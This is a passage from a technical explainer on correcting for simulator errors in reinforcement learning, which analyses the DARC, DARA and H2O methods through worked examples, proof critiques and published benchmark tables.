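Dividing every reward by five doesn't change the task. The detour is still the better route in reality, by the same proportion, and an ordinary algorithm would rank the routes as before. But the penalty stays at 0.79, because it is measured in units of log-probability and has no connection to the units of reward. Any divisor above about 1.8 makes the policy switch. (These comparisons leave out the entropy bonus, which would make the policy mix the two routes.)

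The cause is the factor exp(total reward) in the derivation, which makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as desirable for each extra unit of reward. With the original rewards, arriving by the shortcut is e², or 7.4, times as desirable as arriving by the detour, which outweighs its being about a third as likely. Lucky successes on the shortcut therefore dominate the trajectories that DARC tries to imitate. When the rewards are divided by five, the factor is only e^0.4, or about 1.5, so the detour dominates.

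Making the rewards very small doesn't solve the problem. If the detour's reward were only 2, the shortcut would be the better route in reality, worth 3 against 1.9. Dividing the rewards by ten would then give the shortcut 0.9 − 0.79 = 0.11 and the detour 0.19, so the policy would take the detour, the worse route, because the simulator models it well. The right scale depends on the real values, which the engineer doesn't know. Eysenbach and colleagues mention that one could adjust the weight on Δr during training, but leave this to future work.

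Even when the penalty leads to the right choice, it can leave value estimates too high. The shortcut's score of 1.01, for example, is about 5 in the original units, which is still above its true value.

### What the theorem guarantees

DARC comes with a proof that its policy is close to the best one for the real system. It relies on the assumption, mentioned earlier, that the simulator can produce every real transition, since otherwise the best real policy might depend on behaviour that nobody can practise there. The simulator may allow things that reality does not, such as walking through a missing wall. The result is:

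real return of DARC's policy ≥ real return of the best policy − 4 R_max √(ε/2)

Returns here include the entropy bonus, and R_max is the highest such return of any trajectory. The theorem also assumes that, for the policy that is best in reality, the expected returns in the simulator and in reality differ by at most 2 R_max √(ε/2).

Maximising the corrected reward is equivalent to maximising the ordinary simulated reward while keeping the dynamics gap, summed over a policy's own simulated episode, at or below ε on average. The meaning of ε appears only in the paper's appendix. An engineer doesn't choose ε. In the proof, a suitable value is only asserted to exist.

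For any policy within the limit, the simulated and real returns differ by at most 2 R_max √(ε/2). DARC's policy has the highest simulated return of all these policies. If the policy with the highest real return is also within the limit, the worst case is that DARC's policy has a real return 2 R_max √(ε/2) below its simulated return, while the best policy's is the same amount above. DARC's real return is therefore at most 4 R_max √(ε/2) below the best policy's.

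The weak point in the proof is the claim that the best real policy is within the limit. Eysenbach and colleagues assume only that this policy's returns in the simulator and the real world are similar, then infer that its dynamics gap is small. A small gap does guarantee similar returns, but returns can also be similar when the gap is enormous, as when the robot in the earlier example drifted to different sides of the detour. The proof therefore needs a stronger assumption than the one in the theorem. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) state the stronger assumption in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* and call it stringent.

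The example of the robot at the fork satisfies even the stronger assumption, because the best policy in the real world takes the detour, where the gap is zero. With the original rewards, DARC's policy takes the shortcut, so ε must be at least 0.79 to include that policy. With R_max = 10, the guarantee then allows a loss of up to 4 × 10 × √(0.79/2), or about 25. The actual loss is 4.6, and no policy could lose more than 10, so the guarantee holds but rules nothing out.

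The same happens in most realistic tasks. If returns lie between 0 and R_max, the bound is informative only when ε, the total gap over the whole episode, is below 1/8. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the average gap per step would have to be below 0.000125.

### Broken joints and heavier gravity

The case for DARC therefore rests on experiments. One used the robot arm with a joint that worked only in the simulator. Eysenbach and colleagues also broke a joint of HalfCheetah and of a four-legged robot in the same way. For each robot, they chose the joint whose loss most harmed a policy trained only in the simulator. In a fourth task, HalfCheetah earned reward for running in either direction. Running backwards is easier to learn, but the target environment had a wall about three metres behind the start.

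On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat the final performance of ordinary training in the target environment, using a fifth to a tenth of the target experience. It usually took one target step for every ten simulated steps, but one for every thirty in the wall task. Its advantage over simpler methods was less consistent. On the arm and the broken HalfCheetah, a policy trained in the simulator and then fine-tuned in the target did about as well. Each result comes from three training runs.

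Eysenbach and colleagues note that DARC worked best on tasks that the simulated robot could complete in many ways, only some of which suited the target. This fits how the penalty works, because a robot with a dead joint can learn a gait that doesn't use that joint, and the gap along that gait is small.

Guo and colleagues tested tasks with no such way around. In one set, the joint was frozen in the simulator but worked in the target. In another, the target had 1.5 times normal gravity, which affects almost every movement.

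| Task | DARC in simulator | DARC in target | Best policy in target | DARAIL in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, joint frozen in simulator | 6,995 | 4,133 | 8,543 | 7,067 |
| HalfCheetah, heavier target gravity | 4,897 | 653 | 6,894 | 4,093 |
| Four-legged robot, heavier target gravity | 2,170 | 1,587 | 5,320 | 3,472 |
| Two-legged walker, heavier target gravity | 4,130 | 257 | 4,254 | 4,409 |

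They attribute the losses to DARC's objective, which makes the policy's simulated trajectories resemble good real ones but doesn't ensure that the same actions will produce those trajectories in reality. Their own method, DARAIL, trains a second policy to reproduce DARC's simulated sequence of states under the target's physics, using different actions if necessary. This requires additional target data, but DARC did not improve when they gave it the same amount.

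Guo and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on choosing a penalty over reweighting. Eysenbach and colleagues added the logarithm of the ratio to the reward because reweighting, which multiplies the training error by the ratio itself, is often unstable. Reweighting also did poorly in their tests. In Guo and colleagues' two main sets of tasks, reweighting beat DARC in seven of eight cases, although its results depended heavily on how tightly they capped the ratio.

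### DARA: the same correction for two fixed datasets

*DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) removed the need for live interaction. Its method, dynamics-aware reward augmentation, starts with a small log from the target system and a larger one from a source with different dynamics. It trains the two classifiers on these logs and corrects the rewards in the source log once. Any offline algorithm can then train a policy on both logs.

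The corrected reward is r + ηΔr, where the constant η sets the strength of the penalty. In the derivation, η divides the reward inside the exponential, so raising η has the same effect as shrinking the rewards. At the fork, any η above about 1.8 makes the policy take the detour. DARA thus lets users adjust for the scale of the rewards, but they still have to choose η and can't test their choice directly with a fixed log.

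Liu and colleagues also assume deterministic dynamics, so each logged transition shows exactly what the real system does after that action. The limits described earlier for the ratio in deterministic systems therefore apply to the size of DARA's correction.

In the main tests, the source log came from robots with a different body mass, and DARA received only 10% of the usual target log. A medium log comes from one mediocre policy, a medium-replay log from training such a policy, and a medium-expert log from both a mediocre and an expert policy. These are the normalised scores with CQL as the offline algorithm.

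| Target log | 10% of log alone | With source log, uncorrected | With source log, corrected | Full log alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 43.0 | 44.9 | 59.3 | 58.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 9.6 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 48.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 59.7 | 53.6 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| Walker, medium | 42.9 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 79.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 49.5 | 63.5 | 93.3 | 111.0 |

Across six offline algorithms and eight logs, the correction raised the score in 44 of 48 comparisons, though often by only a point or two. On the hopper's medium-replay log, the source data hurt performance, and the correction mostly failed to reverse this.

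Liu and colleagues also tested a real four-legged robot on a course with stairs. The real log contained no rewards, so they used it only to correct the simulated log, and trained the policy on simulated data alone. The average distance per episode rose for all three sets of data, from 0.85 to 1.35, from 1.15 to 1.41 and from 1.27 to 1.55.

*Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Long, 2026) reports a comparison much less favourable to DARA. Each method was given a million source transitions and only 5,000 from the target. On 12 locomotion tasks, DARA's scores totalled 297.9, while implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm trained on the same mixture with no correction, totalled 326.6. On eight tasks with a robotic hand, DARA totalled 251.8 and implicit Q-learning 300.7. Liu and Long's own method, which weights source transitions by how well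 their Bellman targets agree with the target system's, scored 584.2 and 453.4. They argue that two transitions can look alike and still lead to very different returns. The small target log is another likely cause of DARA's poor results, since it gives DARA's classifiers little data to learn from.

### Logs from poor policies

DARC can also run on a fixed log, without periodically collecting target data. Niu and colleagues tested it this way in 2022 as a baseline for H2O. On a HalfCheetah log recorded by a random policy, with doubled gravity in the simulator, DARC returned 357, with a standard deviation of 617 over three runs. CQL returned 2,465 using only the log. Soft actor-critic returned 4,513 using only the faulty simulator, so DARC did far worse than a method that ignored the log. With altered friction, DARC returned 537, CQL 2,465 and soft actor-critic 2,684.

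On one of the better logs, however, DARC did best. With altered friction and a medium-expert log, it returned 9,038, compared with 6,745 for H2O and 3,748 for CQL. Niu and colleagues suggest that DARC may need high-quality data because its derivation matches the policy's trajectories to those of an idealised optimal policy in the real system.

That explanation is doubtful, because the formula for Δr doesn't include the quality of the logged behaviour. With accurate classifiers, a clumsy policy's log would give the same correction as an expert's if it covered the same states and actions. Poor coverage seems the more likely problem. A random policy hardly runs, so its log contains little data on running, and the classifiers have to extrapolate to the states the trained policy usually visits. In Niu and colleagues' implementation, Δr can reach −4 at each step. A return of 4,513 over 1,000 steps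 is about 4.5 per step, so a wrong correction can cancel most of the reward for running.

A log of fast but clumsy running would distinguish between the two explanations. The closest evidence comes from Liu and Long, who also tested DARA with expert target logs. DARA beat uncorrected training in only two of six cases, and by less than one point in each, so expert data were not enough to make the correction useful, at least with 5,000 transitions.

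## How does H2O penalise and reweight simulated experience?

DARC trains its policy on simulated transitions and uses real ones only for its classifiers. H2O (dynamics-aware hybrid offline-and-online reinforcement learning) also trains the Q-function directly on the real log. Niu and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as the first method to learn from a fixed real log and a live, imperfect simulator at the same time.

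H2O builds on CQL, with a gap penalty in place of CQL's downward push and with reweighting of the simulated transitions.

### The training loop

H2O repeats six steps:

1. The current policy acts in the simulator, and a buffer stores the resulting transitions.
2. The transition classifier and the visit classifier train on logged and simulated transitions.
3. Their outputs give a dynamics ratio for each simulated transition and a gap for each simulated state and action.
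4. The Q-function takes a small step toward minimising the objective below.
5. The policy moves toward actions with higher Q-values, plus an entropy bonus, at states from both the log and the buffer.
6. A second copy of the Q-function, which supplies the Bellman targets, moves slightly toward the current one.

The objective in step 4 is

β × [ln Σ ω(s, a) exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the logged actions]
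+ ½ × average squared Bellman error on the log
+ ½ × average of (dynamics ratio × squared Bellman error) on simulated transitions

β sets the strength of the penalty (in CQL's formula, the same letter stood for an action's frequency in the log). The weight ω(s, a) is the KL divergence u(s, a) divided by the sum of u over all states and actions, so it is each state-action pair's share of the total gap.

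The objective averages the Bellman errors on logged and simulated data separately and gives each average half the weight. Adding simulated data therefore doesn't reduce the log's weight, unlike in the pooling example, where 900 simulated attempts outweighed 100 real ones.

H2O relies on the simulator to correct large extrapolation errors, whereas CQL lowers the estimated values of the policy's preferred actions at logged states. If training on a log of detours leads the network to value the shortcut at 12, the policy tries the shortcut in the simulator, and the results pull the estimate toward 9. That is still too high, but the remaining error comes from the simulator's physics rather than the network's extrapolation.

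### Where the penalty comes from

Niu and colleagues derive the penalty from a more general objective, which lowers the average Q-value under some distribution d of states and actions and raises the average on the log. They want d to concentrate where the gap is large, so they choose the d that maximises

average Q under d − KL divergence of d from ω

The divergence term keeps d close to the normalised gap, while the other term shifts d toward high Q-values. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that d sums to 1, gives

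d(s, a) = ω(s, a) exp Q(s, a) / Σ ω exp Q

Under this d, Q − ln(d/ω) equals ln Σ ω exp Q for every state and action. Substituting d back therefore replaces the maximisation with the weighted log-sum-exp in H2O's objective, which is a soft maximum of the Q-values.

The derivative of that soft maximum with respect to one Q-value is d(s, a), so d also gives each action's share of the downward push. Suppose action A has five times the gap of action B, but B's value is 2 higher. A's share is proportional to 5 and B's to e², or about 7.4, so B receives about 60% of the push. The penalty is greatest for simulated actions with both a high value and a large gap, which are the ones a policy is most likely to exploit. If the gap is zero for every action except one, as at the fork, that action receives the whole push and the soft maximum equals its Q-value.

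In long tasks, value can matter much more than the gap. H2O's better policies on HalfCheetah return about 7,000 over 1,000 steps, or 7 per step, so with γ = 0.99 Q-values can reach about 700. The soft maximum compares transitions from different states, whose values can easily differ by 5 on that scale. A difference of 5 multiplies a transition's weight by e⁵, or about 148, which outweighs a hundredfold difference in gap. The penalty then falls mostly on the simulated transitions with the highest values, unless their estimated gap is close to zero. Niu and colleagues liken the soft maximum to robust optimisation, which guards against the worst case. They also tried an ordinary average weighted by ω, which scored about the same on most tasks but was less reliable when they changed the friction.

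### Reweighting the Bellman error

The penalty doesn't correct the Bellman targets, which still use next states from the simulator's physics. The ideal simulated error would use next states from the real system, but nobody can observe those for an arbitrary simulated action. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, gets the same average from simulated next states by multiplying each one's contribution by the dynamics ratio:

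average over real s′ of (error)² = average over simulated s′ of [P_real(s′ | s, a) / P_sim(s′ | s, a)] × (error)²

In 100 simulated attempts at the shortcut, the robot succeeds 90 times and falls 10 times. The dynamics ratio is 1/3 for a success and 7 for a fall, so the successes count as 30 and the falls as 70. The Q-value that minimises the weighted error is 10 × 30/100 = 3, the shortcut's true value.

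The 2022 paper prints the ratio inside the square, which would weight each transition by the ratio squared. The successes would then count as 10 and the falls as 490, and the shortcut's value would be 0.2. This appears to be a notation error, because the preceding line of the derivation leads to the form with the ratio outside. Niu and colleagues put the ratio outside when they restated H2O's objective in the *H2O+* paper. Lyu and colleagues, who reproduced H2O from its official code for their 2024 benchmark, did the same.

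*Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (Sifaou and Simeone, 2025) uses the same form in a method that chooses among several simulators of different accuracy and cost. The method trains three policies with H2O, each on a random subset of about half the log, and treats a policy as more likely to be the best when its H2O loss on new simulated data is lower. It then picks the simulator expected to give the most information per unit of cost about which policy is best.

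On HalfCheetah, with simulators at 1.25, 2 and 2.75 times normal gravity, the method earned higher returns across budgets than using only the cheapest simulator, using only the most accurate one, or dividing the budget evenly. However, a Q-function that fits the data with low loss doesn't necessarily produce a policy that earns a high return. The method's theoretical guarantee also assumes that the most accurate simulator matches reality exactly, so it doesn't cover the case H2O was designed for, in which the simulator is imperfect.

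Reweighting changes an estimate by shifting weight between different outcomes of the same action, which limits it in a way the shortcut example doesn't show. If a simulator always produces the same next state for an action, and the log doesn't contain that action, there is no other outcome to shift weight to. In a table of Q-values, w × (Q − target)² is smallest when Q equals the target, for any positive weight w, so a wrong target counted at 2% still determines the Q-value.

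In a neural network, however, neighbouring transitions affect the same parameters, so giving one transition a low weight lets its neighbours dominate. This probably explains why reweighting matters in nearly deterministic physics engines. On one HalfCheetah task with altered gravity, removing reweighting hurt H2O much more than removing the penalty did.

### The cap on the weights

Large weights make training unstable, because a single rare transition can dominate a batch. H2O therefore limits the weight on a simulated transition to between 0.00001 and 1. The lower limit has no effect, since the squashed classifier outputs already keep the ratio above about 1/55. The upper limit matters a great deal, because with it H2O can still discount outcomes that the simulator predicts too often but cannot give extra weight to those it predicts too rarely.

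At the fork, the 90 simulated successes still count as 30, but the 10 falls now count as 10 instead of 70. The shortcut's estimated value becomes 10 × 30/40 = 7.5, compared with 7.6 for the detour, so the policy correctly takes the detour by a margin of 0.1. If the detour succeeded 90% of the time instead of 95%, it would be worth 7.2 and the policy would take the shortcut, whose true value is 3.

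With the cap, each outcome's total weight is the smaller of its real and simulated probabilities. For the shortcut, the weights are 0.3 for a success and 0.1 for a fall. Swapping the real and simulated probabilities would leave these weights unchanged, so the capped estimate can't show which set is right. If the simulator predicted 30% success and the real rate were 90%, the true value would be 9, but capped reweighting would still give 7.5.

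The cap does give real attempts more relative weight, however, because the capped weights for the shortcut add up to 0.4 per simulated attempt instead of 1. If shortcuts make up 10% of the log and 60% of simulated visits, combining the two sources gives the shortcut a value of about 8.1 without reweighting and about 6.2 with capped weights.

Reweighting can't add outcomes that the simulator never produces, even if the weights are uncapped. In a simulator without falls, every attempt at the shortcut succeeds, so the reweighted value is 10 whatever the weights are, and only falls recorded in the log could lower it.

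Lyu and colleagues used nearly the same limits, 0.0001 to 1, for a simpler baseline that reweights simulated data without a penalty, citing training stability. A higher cap would bring the estimate closer to the truth if the ratios were accurate. A cap of 3, for example, would count the 10 falls as 30 and value the shortcut at 5. But the classifiers that produce the ratios may have seen few real examples, and a higher cap gives their mistakes more influence.

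### The penalty as a change in reward

Niu and colleagues show that the penalty has nearly the same effect as changing the reward. They replace the soft maximum with the ω-weighted average, assume a separate table entry for every state and action, and assume that the dynamics ratio is exact. Let d_log(s, a) be the share of logged transitions that start with this state and action, and d_sim(s, a) the share of simulated ones. With exact ratios, both sources have the same Bellman target on average, the one that real physics would give. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

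β × [ω − d_log] + [d_log + d_sim] × (Q − target) = 0

and therefore

Q = target − β × (ω − d_log) / (d_log + d_sim)

The last term penalises a state-action pair when its share of the gap exceeds its share of the log. When its share of the log is larger, the term becomes a bonus and raises the Q-value above its target. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that this overestimates values, but argue that it encourages exploration in well-understood regions and may reduce variance.

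At the fork, the shortcut has the whole gap, so its ω is 1 and the detour's is 0. With the same shares as before, the formula gives (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 + 0.6) = 1.29 for the shortcut and (0 − 0.9)/(0.9 + 0.4) = −0.69 for the detour. We can isolate the penalty's effect by applying it to the uncorrected simulated values, which are 9 for the shortcut and 7.6 for the detour. With β = 0.01, it lowers the shortcut's value by only 0.013, and the policy still takes the shortcut. With β = 1, the shortcut falls to 7.71 and the detour rises to 8.29, so the policy switches to the detour. The detour's bonus accounts for about a third of the change in the difference between the two values.

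| Correction applied | Shortcut | Detour | Policy takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (simulated values) | 9 | 7.6 | Shortcut |
| Penalty only, β = 0.01 | 8.99 | 7.61 | Shortcut |
| Penalty only, β = 1 | 7.71 | 8.29 | Detour |
| Exact reweighting only | 3 | 7.6 | Detour |
| Capped reweighting only | 7.5 | 7.6 | Detour |
| Capped reweighting, the log's own attempts and β = 0.01 | 6.15 | 7.61 | Detour |
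| True value | 3 | 7.6 | Detour |

Replacing the soft maximum with an average is a rougher approximation than it may seem. Niu and colleagues bound the difference between the two and suggest that the approximation is reasonable when Q-values are large and don't vary too much. But only the variation matters, because adding a constant to every Q-value leaves the difference unchanged. For two equally weighted values of 7 and 9, the average is 8 and the soft maximum is 8.43, while the bound allows a soft maximum as high as 13.1. The bound grows exponentially with the spread of the values, so it is uninformative for tasks like HalfCheetah.

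### A fixed amount of penalty

Because the ω values sum to 1, the total downward push is always β, however accurate the simulator is. The penalty depends only on the gaps' relative sizes, so doubling every gap leaves it unchanged. Suppose the real shortcut succeeded 89% of the time, against 90% in the simulator. The shortcut's KL divergence would be only about 0.0005, but the detour's is zero, so the shortcut's ω would still be 1. With β = 1, the penalty would again move the policy to the detour, although the shortcut is worth 8.9 in reality. In a larger task, the effect is milder because many transitions share the push.

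The formula also implies a penalty of βω/d_sim for actions missing from the log, so the penalty grows as the policy visits those actions less. Niu and colleagues present this as an advantage because it avoids heavy penalties on frequently visited actions with a small gap.

The implementation behaves differently because H2O can't sum over every state and action, so it computes ω within each batch of simulated transitions. An action that appears twice as often in the buffer receives twice the push, so the number of visits cancels out, and the penalty on an unlogged action becomes β times its gap relative to the average gap in the batch. H2O's buffer holds ten times as many transitions as the log to bring the batches closer to an even sample of all states and actions, but it still contains only states and actions that the policies visited during training.

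With β = 0.01, an unlogged action with ten times the average gap would lose 0.1 per step, which is small beside the 5 to 7 points per step that HalfCheetah policies earn. Reweighting can make the penalty's effect much larger, because a low weight reduces the Bellman target's influence on the Q-value. At a weight of 1/55, the lowest that H2O's classifiers allow, the loss would be 5.5 per step. The two corrections therefore reinforce each other where the simulator's predictions look very unlikely, even if each has little effect alone. This calculation uses the weighted average, and the soft maximum would apply more of the penalty to high-valued transitions.

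These are the main settings in Niu and colleagues' experiments:

| Setting | Simulated tasks | Real wheel-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty strength β | 0.01 | 0.1 for standing still, 1 for moving straight |
| Weight on simulated errors | 0.00001 to 1 | same |
| Limits on the estimated gap | 10⁻⁴⁵ to 10 | same |
| Next states sampled for each gap estimate | 10 | 10 |
| Buffer size | 10 times the log | same |
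| Batch size | 256 or 512 | 32 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The lower limit on the gap keeps ω positive, as the derivation requires. Without it, ω could fall to zero or below, because a KL divergence, though never truly negative, can come out negative when estimated from ten sampled next states.

As with DARC, the right penalty strength depends on the scale of the rewards. Niu and colleagues chose β by hand. They halved it for logs from random policies, to allow more exploration in the simulator, and raised it for the robot because the penalty terms were too small to have enough effect.

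Lyu and colleagues kept β = 0.01 for H2O's original setting, but found that β = 10 worked better when they reversed the sources, using a fixed simulated dataset and live access to the target. The reversed version had a different objective, so the two values aren't directly comparable, but the thousandfold difference shows that a good value for one setting may not suit another.

### What the lower-bound theorem claims

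Niu and colleagues also argue from theory that H2O is cautious. According to their theorem, H2O's estimate of V(s), the value of a state, is no higher than the true value wherever the gap is large enough. V(s) is the average Q-value of the actions the policy takes in that state. They conclude that this "allows for safe policy learning", although a cautious estimate does not guarantee that the policy will avoid those states or act safely.

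The theorem uses the simplified objective with the weighted average, a table of Q-values and exact dynamics ratios. Its basic version also assumes that the log is large enough to rule out sampling error. A state qualifies if

sum of ω(s, a) over actions > sum of d_log(s, a) × ζ(s, a) over actions

The factor ζ is never below 1. With μ(a | s) as the frequency of an action in the log at that state, it is

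ζ(s, a) = [d_log(s) × M + d_sim(s)] / [d_log(s) × μ(a | s)/π(a | s) + d_sim(s)]

where M is the largest value of μ/π among the actions at that state. In plain terms, the state's share of the gap has to exceed its share of the log by a margin that depends on how far the policy has moved from the logged behaviour.

Suppose the fork is one of many states in a larger task, it appears equally often in the log and in simulation, and 10% of the logged choices there are shortcuts. If the policy takes each route half the time, the fork's share of the gap has to exceed about 1.1 times its share of the log. If the policy takes the detour only 1% of the time, the threshold rises to about 9.2 times. The condition is harder to meet when the policy has switched from the well-tested detour to the shortcut, which is when a lower bound would be most useful.

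The original fork never qualifies. The robot makes only one decision, so there is only one state. That state's shares of the gap and the log are both 1, so ζ is at least 1.

If the ratios are exact, as the theorem assumes, the penalty is also mostly unnecessary. Without sampling error, the reweighted Bellman errors would already lead to the true values, and the penalty would only move the estimates away from them. The penalty is useful when the ratios are wrong or capped, and the theorem doesn't cover either case.

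A second version of the theorem allows for sampling error in the log. It assumes that rewards depend only on the state and action and lie between 0 and R_max, and that the error in the transition probabilities shrinks with the square root of n, the number of logged examples of the state and action. It then adds this term to the threshold:

γ × C × R_max × [d_log(s) × M + d_sim(s)] / [β × (1 − γ) × √n]

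C is a constant that depends on the required confidence level. If n is zero, the term is infinite, so no unchecked region can qualify. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01, the factor γ/[β(1 − γ)] is 9,900, so even well-covered states need a very large gap or a lot of data to qualify. Niu and colleagues recommend a "reasonably large" β to reduce this term, but used 0.01 in their simulated experiments.

### A gap in the proof

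The proof in the paper's appendix contains an error that affects both versions of the theorem. It begins correctly by averaging the reward adjustment over the policy's actions. This average, Δ(s), is positive for a penalty and negative for a bonus. The theorem's condition ensures that Δ(s) is positive, so each update sets the state's value below its Bellman target by βΔ(s).

The target, however, includes the estimated value of the next state, which has its own adjustment. Repeating the updates until they converge gives

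estimated V(s) = true V(s) − β × [Δ(s) + γ × average Δ one step later + γ² × average Δ two steps later + …]

The proof's step from a positive Δ(s) to a positive sum relies on the matrix that adds up these terms being positive semi-definite. That property concerns a weighted total over all states and doesn't determine the sign at any single state. Bonuses at later states can therefore outweigh a penalty at the current one. Such bonuses are hard to avoid because ω and d_log both sum to 1. If some state-action pairs have a larger share of the gap than of the log, others must have a smaller share and receive a bonus.

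A small counterexample shows the problem. A robot comes down a ramp into a hall and stays there, with one available action in each place. In the simulator, the robot sometimes gets stuck on the ramp, but this never happens in reality. The simulator models the hall perfectly, so the whole gap is on the ramp, and ω is 1 there and 0 in the hall. Suppose that each source spends 36% of its steps on the ramp and 64% in the hall. The adjustment is then (1 − 0.36)/0.72, or about 0.9, on the ramp and (0 − 0.64)/1.28 = −0.5 in the hall. The ramp satisfies the theorem's condition, since 1 is greater than 0.36.

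In reality, the robot leaves the ramp after one step and collects the hall's bonus at every step from then on. With γ = 0.99, the sum is

0.9 − 0.5 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.9 − 0.5 × 99 = −48.6

H2O therefore overvalues the ramp by 48.6β, although the theorem implies that it can't overvalue the ramp at all. The error is about 0.5 with β = 0.01 and 48.6 with β = 1, the setting for the robot's moving task. Rewards in that task were close to 15 per step, so true values could be around 1,500, which would make the error about 3%. The error is small at these settings, but it is in the unsafe direction, and it occurs when a brief passage through a high-gap region leads to a long stay in familiar territory, as it does with many risky shortcuts.

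CQL's proof also adds up adjustments at later states, but the step is valid there because CQL compares the policy's actions with the logged actions separately at each state. Its adjustment, averaged over the policy's own actions, is α × (average of π/μ − 1), which is never negative, so every term in the sum has the right sign. H2O compares shares across all states at once, so it can give a whole state a bonus.

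Dropping the term that raises the values of logged actions would repair H2O's proof. The adjustment would become βω/(d_log + d_sim), which can't be negative, so under the theorem's other assumptions no state's value would be too high. But estimates would be lower overall, and H2O would lose the bonus that favours well-tested actions such as the detour. With only the penalty left, the policy would switch at the fork when β exceeded about 0.98, instead of about 0.71.

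## Does using both sources beat using one, and which part helps?

H2O's proofs don't show that its policies perform well, so the evidence for training on both sources has to come from experiments. A fair test compares the combination with the better of the two sources used alone. At the fork, a policy trained on a log of detours already makes the right choice, so adding a simulator can't improve it. The combination helps when the log contains only shortcuts. A policy trained on that log alone takes the shortcut and earns 3, and so does a policy trained only in the simulator, where the shortcut is worth 9. With both sources, the log can correct the shortcut's value to 3, and the simulator supplies the missing detour, worth 7.6.

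### The standard test

Most experiments replace the real machine with a second simulation. An unmodified physics task stands in for reality, and a copy with altered physics serves as the simulator. The policy trains on a log from the unmodified task and on live experience in the altered copy. Its score is its average return in the unmodified task.

In 2022, Niu and colleagues ran their main tests on HalfCheetah, using a simulator with one of three faults: doubled gravity, friction cut to 0.3 times its normal value, or random noise with a standard deviation of 1 added to every component of the action. HalfCheetah's actions only range from −1 to 1, so noise of that size is often larger than the intended action. The logs came from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning.

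This setup is easier than a real deployment in some ways. Each copy has a single fault that applies everywhere, and the state and reward mean the same thing in both versions. Researchers can also try a policy in the stand-in for reality as often as they like, so they can choose settings that an engineer with only a log would have to guess.

### H2O's results in 2022

The table gives average returns and standard deviations over five training runs. Soft actor-critic (SAC) used only the faulty simulator and CQL used only the log.

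| Log | Fault | SAC, simulator alone | CQL, log alone | DARC | H2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Gravity | 4,513 ± 513 | 6,066 ± 73 | 5,011 ± 456 | 7,085 ± 416 |
| Medium | Friction | 2,684 ± 2,646 | 6,066 ± 73 | 6,113 ± 104 | 6,848 ± 445 |
| Medium | Joint noise | 4,137 ± 805 | 6,066 ± 73 | 5,484 ± 171 | 7,212 ± 236 |
| Medium-replay | Gravity | 4,513 ± 513 | 5,774 ± 214 | 5,105 ± 460 | 6,813 ± 289 |
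| Medium-replay | Friction | 2,684 ± 2,646 | 5,774 ± 214 | 5,503 ± 263 | 5,928 ± 896 |
| Medium-replay | Joint noise | 4,137 ± 805 | 5,774 ± 214 | 5,137 ± 225 | 6,747 ± 427 |
| Medium-expert | Gravity | 4,513 ± 513 | 3,748 ± 892 | 4,759 ± 353 | 4,707 ± 779 |
| Medium-expert | Friction | 2,684 ± 2,646 | 3,748 ± 892 | 9,038 ± 1,480 | 6,745 ± 562 |
| Medium-expert | Joint noise | 4,137 ± 805 | 3,748 ± 892 | 5,288 ± 104 | 5,280 ± 1,329 |

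H2O's average was higher than both single-source averages in all nine cases. Its lead of 1,019 over CQL on the medium log with doubled gravity is solid, at more than five times the standard error of the difference. Other leads could be chance, such as the lead of 154 on the medium-replay log with altered friction, where H2O's runs varied by 896.

DARC had the highest average on all three medium-expert rows, though two of its leads over H2O were tiny. The single-source comparison also looks least trustworthy on the medium-expert log. This log adds expert data to medium data, yet CQL's return falls from 6,066 on the medium log to 3,748. H2O's returns are also lower than on the medium log for every fault. Either CQL was badly tuned for the mixed data, or some part of its design that H2O inherits handles such data poorly.

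Training on more real data didn't always help. Niu and colleagues also tested DARC+, which trains DARC's policy and Q-function on both the log and simulated transitions. It scored below ordinary DARC in seven of the nine cases, and in two cases on the medium-expert log its returns collapsed to 72 and 733.

The other tests used three runs each. With a log from a random policy and a simulator with doubled gravity, the log added almost nothing. H2O returned 4,602, compared with 4,513 for the simulator alone. On the two-legged walker with a medium-replay log, H2O had the highest average for all three simulator faults, but the runs varied too much to support a firm ranking. With doubled gravity, for example, H2O returned 2,187 ± 1,103 and CQL returned 1,445 ± 1,077.

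### Which part of H2O helps

Niu and colleagues removed the gap penalty and reweighting, separately and together, on the medium-replay log with doubled gravity. They also tried a uniform penalty, which treats all simulated transitions alike.

| | Gap-aware penalty | Uniform penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reweighting | 6,813 ± 289 | 6,675 ± 179 | 6,501 ± 147 |
| Without reweighting | 4,721 ± 196 | 5,223 ± 198 | 5,290 ± 356 |

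Reweighting helped most, raising the return by between 1,211 and 2,092, depending on the penalty. With reweighting and no penalty, the policy still beat CQL, which scored 5,774 using only the log. Without reweighting, every version scored below CQL, so adding the simulator lowered the return.

The penalty contributed much less. If each figure averages five runs, as in the main tests, the full method's lead of 312 over the version without a penalty is about twice its standard error, which suggests that the penalty helps. The gap-aware penalty's lead over the uniform one is only 138, with a standard error of about 150, so we can't tell whether aiming the penalty at high-gap transitions helps.

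Without reweighting, the gap-aware penalty scored about 500 points below the uniform penalty and 570 below no penalty. The simplified formula from the previous section doesn't explain this, since it implies that a penalty of strength 0.01 should hardly matter unless reweighting amplifies it. A possible cause is H2O's soft maximum, which concentrates the penalty on the simulated transitions with the highest values. On HalfCheetah, those tend to be the fast-running ones that a good policy needs.

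The test also doesn't show why reweighting helped. Because H2O caps its weights at 1, reweighting discounts outcomes that are unlikely in reality but also reduces the simulator's total influence compared with the log. Niu and colleagues didn't run a control that multiplied every simulated error by the same constant, chosen to match the average weight. If that version also scored about 6,500, the classifiers would be adding little, and the benefit would come from trusting the simulator less everywhere.

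All of this evidence comes from one robot, one log and one fault. But it is consistent with the approach Niu and colleagues took a year later in H2O+, which corrects simulated experience without a value penalty.

### How much real data H2O needs

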